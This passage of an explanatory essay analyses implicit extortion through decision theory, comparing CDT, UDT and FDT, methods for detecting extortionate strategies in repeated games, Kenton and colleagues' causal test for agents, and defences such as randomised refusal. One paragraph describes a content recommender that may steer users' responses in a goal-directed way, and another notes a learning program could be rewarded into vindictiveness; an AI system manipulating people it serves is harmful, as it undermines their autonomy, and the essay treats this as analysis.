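so π must be greater than about 0.37. The longer M holds out, the surer T has to be:

| Refusals M punishes, out of 100 | Refusing is better if π is greater than |
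|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.67 |
| 67 or more | Never better |

T also has to be surer if the harm is larger. A protest that cost T $1,000 instead of $150 would raise the limit from 1/3 to 0.9.

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, describes a game of chicken with the same limit. Alice drives towards a driver who is either a perfect predictor of her policy or "crazy". The predictor swerves if Alice's policy is to keep going, but the crazy driver never swerves. Alice loses 1 if she swerves and 10 if they crash, so she should keep going only if she is at least 90% sure that her policy will affect what the other driver does.

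### Where π comes from

A UDT agent judges policies by its prior beliefs, so it has to use the probability each explanation had before any protest happened. Suppose T initially believed that 6% of companies like itself have customers who dislike any change, and that another 4% have a rival who would fake protests against a company it expected to give in. The remaining 90% can change their products without protest, so they don't affect how T should respond to protests. Of the companies that would face protests if their policy were to give in, 40% have a rival faking them, so π is 0.4.

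A policy of giving in to protests then costs an average of $10 per planned change (10% of $100), while ignoring them costs $9 (6% of $150), so T should ignore protests. If only 2% of companies had such a rival, π would be 0.25. Giving in would then cost an average of $8 and ignoring protests would still cost $9, so T should give in.

If the rival forecasts T's policy perfectly, it never fakes protests against a T that ignores them, so every protest such a T faces comes from genuine customers. T loses $50 each time it ignores one, and may even be able to work out that the protests are genuine. But if T started to listen for that reason, the rival would foresee this and start faking protests.

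### Is the decision theory or the model at fault?

An ideal UDT agent would make this calculation without anyone suggesting it, because its prior would already include hidden manipulators. The T that gave in earlier had no hidden manipulators in its model, so its beliefs may have been wrong rather than its decision theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares judge decision theories by comparing agents only in situations that the agents' models describe accurately. They remark that giving an agent a model in which it is playing checkers when it is really playing chess wouldn't reveal much about its skill at making decisions. By this standard, a UDT agent that gives in because it has never considered that it might face a manipulator isn't a counterexample to UDT.

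A better model wouldn't be enough for every agent, though. Suppose M made an accurate forecast of T's policy before T's first choice, and won't revise it:

| T's decision theory | T knows only that changes lead to protests | T also knows that M's conduct depends on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Gives in | Gives in |
| UDT | Gives in | Refuses |

The CDT agent still treats the forecast as fixed, so T needs both a suitable decision theory and a suitable model.

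But this is only a partial defence of UDT and FDT, because it is unclear how an agent could get the model they need. CDT also needs a model of what depends on what, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed methods for working out causes from observation and experiment. Nobody has comparable methods for the other dependences that matter to FDT. This is the open problem mentioned earlier, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume for now that somebody gives the agent a correct graph.

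They also describe two problems that show why an agent can't get the graph from statistics alone. One is Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The other is the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless.

With the variables renamed, the same probabilities describe Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. A CDT agent can even use the same causal graph for both, but an FDT agent can't. It has to know that the predictor studies how people decide, so the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure, while the cancer doesn't.

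T is in a similar position with its records. If faked protests look exactly like genuine ones, and both follow every change that T tries, another hundred protests won't alter T's initial six-to-four odds.

Experiments don't necessarily help either. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, a CDT agent could in principle learn what it needs from a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns actions to similar agents and records the results. The assignments must be impossible for any predictor to foresee. T could learn from such a trial that changing the product causes protests, but not what would happen if M expected T to make changes as a matter of policy.

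*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that applies for a job as a security guard and sometimes tries actions at random. Stealing once at random might benefit the agent, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. But an interviewer who can read the agent's code won't hire an agent that steals as a matter of policy. T's occasional refusals, described earlier, can mislead T in the opposite direction, by making a policy of refusing look worse than it is.

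### Possibilities T has never considered

Demski and Garrabrant argue that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A real agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it can't hold a complete model of that world. It sometimes has to think of new possibilities, which means its earlier self didn't know enough to make all its decisions in advance.

They connect this to realizability, the assumption that the agent's prior gives the true state of affairs at least some probability. Without this assumption, a Bayesian learner can still predict events nearly as well as the best hypothesis it has considered, but it may fail to identify what causes what. T has this problem. If it has considered only genuine customers, it still predicts every protest correctly, so its forecasts give it no reason to look for another explanation.

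Suppose T later reads about a company that faked protests against a competitor, and realises that this could be happening to it. Should it keep its old policy? Macé and colleagues distinguish two kinds of updateless agent:

- A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan.
- An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of the possibility at the start. It then follows the best policy by that prior, as far as its past actions still allow.

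A closed-minded T would never change its product, because it chose that policy before it had thought of M. An open-minded T would estimate π and start changing its product if π was high enough.

There is no agreed way to choose the new prior. One simple approach is to give each possibility equal weight, which Macé and colleagues use as a deliberately unrealistic example. If T's list contains "real customers" and "a rival", π is 1/2 and T should refuse. If T instead splits "real customers" into three reasons they might complain, π falls to 1/4 and T should give in, although it has learned nothing. Another proposal, "reverse Bayesianism", keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities the same, but doesn't determine how much probability the new one should get. Macé and colleagues find it slightly more realistic to consider what processes produce different kinds of opponent. For example, T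 could ask how many of its rivals would profit from a fake protest.

Open-mindedness also gives others a way to exploit T. In another version of the game of chicken, Alice hasn't yet thought of crazy drivers. The predictor knows that if he keeps going, she will think of them and decide to swerve. So he keeps going, even though he would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues show that an agent that follows the best policy by its revised prior can't always be safe from this kind of exploitation. They think following the best policy matters more. If T were open-minded, M could try to persuade it that some protesters never give up. Someone who wanted T to ignore its real customers could spread rumours of a smear campaign.

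### Are agents special?

A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that the core problem was that simple learners don't distinguish agents from the rest of their environment. They reason in the same way about rain, which comes with clouds, and water balloons, which come with a boy who throws them.

One respondent asked why an agent should get special treatment, since "agent" doesn't seem to be a natural category and everything is just atoms. The respondent blamed three other failures. The learner may have a bad decision theory, which ignores the logical consequences of its choices. It may lack the foresight to see that giving in will attract extorters. Or it may fail to recognise these consequences, even though it would respond well if it recognised them.

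The discussion then turned to whether anyone could do without the category in practice. People find concepts like "agent" and "extortion" very useful, even if FDT is simpler in principle, and FDT may never be practical to compute outside very simple problems. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their equations would be intractable with a realistic model of the world. They expect approximate versions of the theories to have similar strengths and weaknesses, but whoever builds an approximation still has to decide which dependences to leave out.

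According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), an FDT agent's model must represent that some variables depend on agents' decision procedures. But an FDT agent can decide whether to refuse without sorting the world into agents and everything else. The campaigner is an agent, but T can treat his behaviour as unaffected by its policy because he has vowed never to give up. T's policy does affect a simple program that sends demands only to companies that have paid before, even though the program is hardly an agent.

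The category is still a useful shortcut for an agent that can't model everything. Suppose people cause one in five of the harms T meets, and half of those harms are policy-dependent, while none of the others are. Before T knows the source of a particular harm, π is 0.1 and T should give in. If T learns that a person caused it, π rises to 0.5. Under Christiano's figures, that is enough for T to refuse even if it knows nothing else about how that person thinks, provided M wouldn't hold out too long.

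## How can it find out, and what can it do while unsure?

T can start by checking its records. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players' past moves can be enough to recognise an extorter, and Knight and colleagues developed a method for doing this.

### Detecting extortion from a record

They first count how often M cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. This gives estimates of the probabilities p₁ to p₄, in the order used earlier. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, M's strategy is extortionate if:

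- p₁ = (2(p₂ + p₃) + 1)/3
- p₂ + p₃ < 1
- p₄ = 0

Real records seldom fit exactly. In one example, an extorter with a factor of 2 has true probabilities of 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0, but twenty rounds of its play give estimates of 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0, which fail the first condition. Knight and colleagues therefore find the nearest set of probabilities that would force a fixed ratio between the two players' surpluses, and measure its distance from the estimates as the sum of the squared differences. T has reason to be suspicious if the distance is small and the ratio, M's extortion factor, is above 1.

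Some familiar strategies show why T needs both numbers:

| M's play | Distance | Best-fitting factor |
|---|---|---|
| The twenty-round record | 0.04 | 1.94 |
| Tit for tat | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0.06 | −2.89 |
| Always cooperate | 1.24 | 0.06 |

Tit for tat has a distance of zero because it forces equal surpluses, which is a fixed ratio but a fair one.

Knight and colleagues tried the method in a tournament of 204 strategies, where it recovered the factors of known extorters almost perfectly (2.00 for a true factor of 2, and 10.01 for a factor of 10). Extorters with factors of 2, 3 and 4 won about 86% of their matches but came 200th to 202nd in points. The highest scorers cooperated with each other and played extortionately only against weaker strategies. Knight and colleagues take this as evidence that sophisticated players can recognise extortion and defend themselves, although these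 players had learned in training to maximise their scores and didn't use the distance measure. They only suggest that an agent could use the measure during a game, and they warn that it might sometimes need many rounds.

The more often T complies, the less it also learns about how M responds to refusal, and if it always complies it learns nothing about this. Knight and colleagues fill in the missing responses with M's overall rate of cooperation. Suppose T always cooperates with the factor-three extorter described earlier, which then cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven. Filling in 7/11 gives a distance of 0.41, although the true distance is zero.

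### What noise does to the evidence

Occasional mistakes by T can help, because they show how M reacts to moves that T would otherwise never make. Nay and Gilligan (2016), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models*, explain that two players using tit for tat who start with the same move will repeat it for ever, so an observer learns very little about either strategy. If one of them sometimes does the opposite of what it intended, the observer sees how the other responds. Such lapses helped Nay and Gilligan model more than 135,000 decisions by people in prisoner's dilemma experiments. Their best simple model included responses that would never have come up if everyone had followed a strict rule. It predicted 82% of the decisions set aside for testing, compared with 77% for tit for tat.

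Mistakes by M have the opposite effect. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) explains that they make a player with a fixed rule behave as if it were choosing at random with certain probabilities. A tit-for-tat player that makes the wrong move 5% of the time has probabilities of 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05. Knight and colleagues' formula gives this player a distance of only 0.004 and a factor of 1.06, so a fair player looks like a mild extorter. T should therefore ignore factors only slightly above 1.

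Noise can also make fair players harm each other. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes tournaments in which noise reversed 5% of moves. The reversals broke up a group of strategies that otherwise cooperated with one another. A run of punishments may have started with an accident, so T can't conclude from it that someone wants something.

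A real extorter may also be harder to recognise when players misread each other's moves. Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014) proved in *Extortion under Uncertainty* that, with such errors, M can't guarantee itself at least as much as T. M can still keep its gain over a baseline at a fixed multiple of T's, but only if that baseline is above the payoff for mutual defection. For example, with the same average payoffs as before, raising the baseline from 1 to 1.5 would reduce a factor-three extorter's payoff from 3.73 to 3.55 and increase a fully cooperative T's from 1.91 to 2.18. Knight and colleagues' method assumes the lower baseline, so it could miss this weaker kind of extortion.

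These methods all assume that the events T observes are a player's moves. In the hidden smear campaign, T sees protests after its product changes, and it can't find out whether anyone is organising them by counting them more accurately.

### A causal test for agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed a test that could help with this. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

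The paper's main example is a mouse on an icy floor, with a square on either side. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time and going left only 30%. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left.

A second kind of experiment shows what the mouse wants by giving it the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which suggests that it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

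A thermostat is a less clear case. If someone swaps its heater for a cooler, the thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a trained program that has stopped learning.

M can resemble the thermostat. For example, the campaigner who vowed to protest against every product change will now protest regardless of what his protests achieve, so a test today would show the same result as for bad weather. But if he took the vow because he expected T to give in, his protests are still policy-dependent, and T could find this out only by learning why he took it.

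T can use the test without having thought of M. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out someone's decision but includes its direct effects, their method labels those effects as decisions. T could therefore discover that the protests respond to their own results, as decisions do, before it has any idea who is behind them.

However, the formal method can fail to recognize an extorter as an agent. Kenton and colleagues describe an agent whose choice affects another agent's payoff but has no direct effect on its own. It can benefit only if the other agent adapts to its rule, and the method wrongly classifies its choice as chance. M is in a similar position if T models each day separately, because an attack after T has refused can't bring M any money that day. T has to include the effect of today's attack on later payments, or the method will classify M's choice as chance too.

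Kenton and colleagues prove that their method works under assumptions that T could rarely check, including that agents respond optimally to every change. The method also requires varying one thing while holding everything else fixed. This is easy in a simulation, but T can't stop its customers from changing their minds during an experiment.

### Testing M

To apply the idea, T has to change what the harm can achieve and make sure M could know about it. One way is for T to make itself visibly unable to comply. If T publicly signs a contract that obliges it to change its product every month, a rival can no longer gain from protests meant to prevent the changes, but genuine customers who dislike change will still be angry.

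If the protests continue, each change costs T $50 more than leaving the product alone. A contract covering all 300 planned changes could therefore cost T $15,000, plus the cost of arranging it. A shorter contract costs less, but T learns less from it because M may wait for it to end.

T could instead refuse many times in a row and see whether the harm stops. T can abandon this approach more easily. If the harm is natural, ten refusals cost $500 more than complying. If M gives up after the tenth refusal, T recovers the $500 within five days.

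But if M holds out longer, T may wrongly conclude that the harm is natural. Suppose T starts out 40% sure that the harm is policy-dependent, and thinks half of manipulators like M would give up within ten refusals. If the harm continues after the tenth, T's estimate should fall only to 25%.

The problem is worse if M knows that T will comply after ten unsuccessful refusals. M can then attack ten times, at a total cost of $5,000, and recover that from the next fifty payments. In general, M gains by continuing to attack if it expects more than five payments for every attack. To make this unprofitable, T has to refuse on more than one-sixth of the occasions when M could make a demand. If there are 300 such occasions, the test must last more than 50 refusals, which will cost T more than $2,500 if the harm is natural.

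Even if the harm stops, T might not be better off. The shop that penalises T for changing a recipe would stop if T visibly could not keep to the old one, but only because the shop would cancel a contract worth $400 a season. T therefore has to consider its total result as well as the harm.

T can get some evidence without giving anything up. Suppose a rival leaves the market for unrelated reasons and the protests stop soon afterwards. This resembles the experiment in which the mouse's position no longer matters, because the rival wanted T to leave its product alone only to help the rival's sales, which have now ended.

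Someone facing a large automated system may not be able to test it alone. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that aims for the clicks predicted by a model of its users. If the model learns from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the predictions and then the recommendations. The system may therefore influence people in a goal-directed way even if nobody planned this, although an earlier analysis concluded that it would have no incentive to influence their opinions. In Christiano's example of a social network that punishes users for staying away, a single user who stayed away for a month would probably have too little effect on the system to learn anything from its response.

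### Refusing at random

T can also protect itself without deciding who is behind the harm. As we saw earlier, M loses money if it punishes every refusal and T refuses more than one time in six. T could therefore refuse slightly more often than that, on occasions M can't predict. Christiano didn't propose this, but we can calculate the cost from his figures.

If the harm is natural, each refusal costs T $50 more than complying. Refusing one time in six therefore costs T an average of about $8 extra per occasion, compared with $50 for always refusing.

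| T's policy | Average cost if the harm is natural | Cost if M would extort T only at a profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | $100 | $100 |
| Refuse slightly more than one time in six | $108 | $0 |
| Always refuse | $150 | $0 |

The random policy is better than always complying if T thinks the chance of policy-dependent harm is above 1/13, or about 8%, whereas always refusing is better than always complying only if T thinks that chance is above 1/3.

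The share of refusals that T needs rises as M's attacks become cheaper:

| Cost to M of each attack | T must refuse more than | Average extra cost if the harm is natural |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 17% of the time | $8 |
| $100 | 50% | $25 |
| $20 | 83% | $42 |

Suppose M saves money by attacking after only about two-thirds of refusals, as described earlier. If each attack costs $500, T then has to refuse about 23% of the time. This adds about $12 on average.

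This defence works only if M knows about it or finds out. If T refuses one time in six, there is a 16% chance that it will comply with ten requests in a row, and M could easily conclude that T always complies. The policy also does nothing against a manipulator that doesn't care about its own losses. T also has to keep following it, and a CDT agent that didn't expect its refusals to affect anyone would abandon it the first time it had to refuse, since each refusal makes it $50 worse off.

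A published proposal for dealing with open threats leads to the same share. It builds on a rule Yudkowsky described for the ultimatum game. If someone offers you $4 out of $10 when $5 would be fair, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player keeps $6 if you accept, so the unfair offer earns them slightly less on average than the $5 they would get from a fair one, while you still get $4 most of the time.

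The proposal extends this to threats, where you give in just rarely enough that the threatener would have done better to deal fairly. In a game of chicken where the other driver gets 5 if you swerve, −100 if you crash, and 2 from a fair result, you swerve about 97% of the time. In the daily demand, M's fair result is $0. If T pays with probability p, M averages $100 × p − $500 × (1 − p), which is below zero when p is less than 5/6. T should therefore refuse slightly more than one time in six.

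The proposal differs in recommending that T refuse altogether when it doesn't know what the other side stands to gain or lose. This makes sense when someone has made a threat. But if T also refused whenever harm might have come from an unknown manipulator, it would lose $50 each time the harm was natural.

### Pride and vindictiveness

T's preferences can also make it refuse. Schwarz's proud CDT agent, described earlier, is one example, and *On Functional Decision Theory* mentions a vengeful streak as another. A vindictive T doesn't need an unusual decision theory to refuse, because it values M's losses for their own sake, and refusing is one way to cause them.

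T doesn't need to be very vindictive, either. M gains $100 if T pays and loses $500 if T refuses and M attacks, a difference of $600. If T values each dollar M loses at more than 8⅓ cents, refusing is worth the extra $50 T loses by it. If T is only 25% sure that M exists, it has to value M's losses at more than 33 cents per dollar. This motive for refusing therefore weakens when T has less reason to suspect anyone, and a T that is certain the harm is natural complies.

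Pride is a less precise motive, because T can feel that it is giving in even when nobody is pressuring it. A proud T would defy genuine protests, just as it refused to pay the old machine, and would lose $50 each time.

A designer could give a learning program similar preferences. In the discussion under his post, Christiano agreed that changing the reward could make such a program vindictive. The designer could even reward it for following any chosen decision theory, but must decide when to give the reward. A $60 bonus for every refusal would teach the program to refuse even when the harm is natural. To give the bonus only for refusing extorters, someone or something must first recognise them.

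### Changing the stakes

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that T can do more than pay or wait to be hurt. For example, it can negotiate or move away. It can also try to make attacks worse for M or less harmful to T.

The law can raise M's costs. Suppose investigators have a 30% chance of tracing an attack to M, and a court would then fine M $1,000. The average cost of an attack rises from $500 to $800, and M loses money if T refuses more than one time in nine. A law against faked protests could protect T even if T had never considered that protests might be faked. Such a law does T little harm when the protests are genuine, though honest protesters may have to put up with investigations.

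T could also hire its own investigator. Suppose T has 100 changes planned, thinks there is a 25% chance that a rival is faking the protests, and knows that exposing the rival would stop them. If T would otherwise always give in, a conclusive investigation is worth up to $2,500. If the protests are genuine, the investigation would only confirm that T was right to listen. Without an investigator, refusing at random slightly more than one time in six would save T an average of about $1,900, if the rival knew about the policy.

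Reducing the damage can be better still, because it may help whether the harm is natural or comes from an extorter. If T finds a way to cut the loss after each refusal from $150 to $80, refusing becomes $20 cheaper than complying. T saves that much each time if the harm is natural, and an extorter would have to do more harm or demand less. For instance, a company that made it easy for customers to keep the old version of its product would have less to fear from complaints, real or fake. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what it costs to arrange.

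### Caution about unexplained patterns

People are often wary of acting on a pattern they can't explain, especially if they suspect manipulation. Christiano saw this as some protection. He thought an organisation could be vulnerable if it would stop doing something because it had always gone badly, without knowing why.

But a general policy of ignoring unexplained patterns is expensive. Suppose a company notices that twenty of its actions each seem to cause a $150 loss, and that giving up each action would cost $100. An extorter causes one of these losses and would leave the company alone if it expected a refusal. The other nineteen losses have natural causes.

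| Policy towards all twenty patterns | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Give in to all of them | $2,000 |
| Refuse slightly more than one time in six | About $2,060 |
| Ignore all of them | $2,850 |

The company that ignores every pattern escapes the extorter but loses $850 more than a competitor that gives in to everything. When extortion is this rare, even refusing at random costs slightly more than it saves.

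Christiano thought that anyone who stopped using unexplained patterns would be at a serious disadvantage, so he expected no "silver bullet" and no simple remedy from decision theory. He concluded that everyone has to live with some risk of implicit extortion and manage it case by case, considering who might want to manipulate them, how those people could do it, and what incentives and leverage they have. A company might then look closely at protests that help a rival, but simply accept that its old phones crash.
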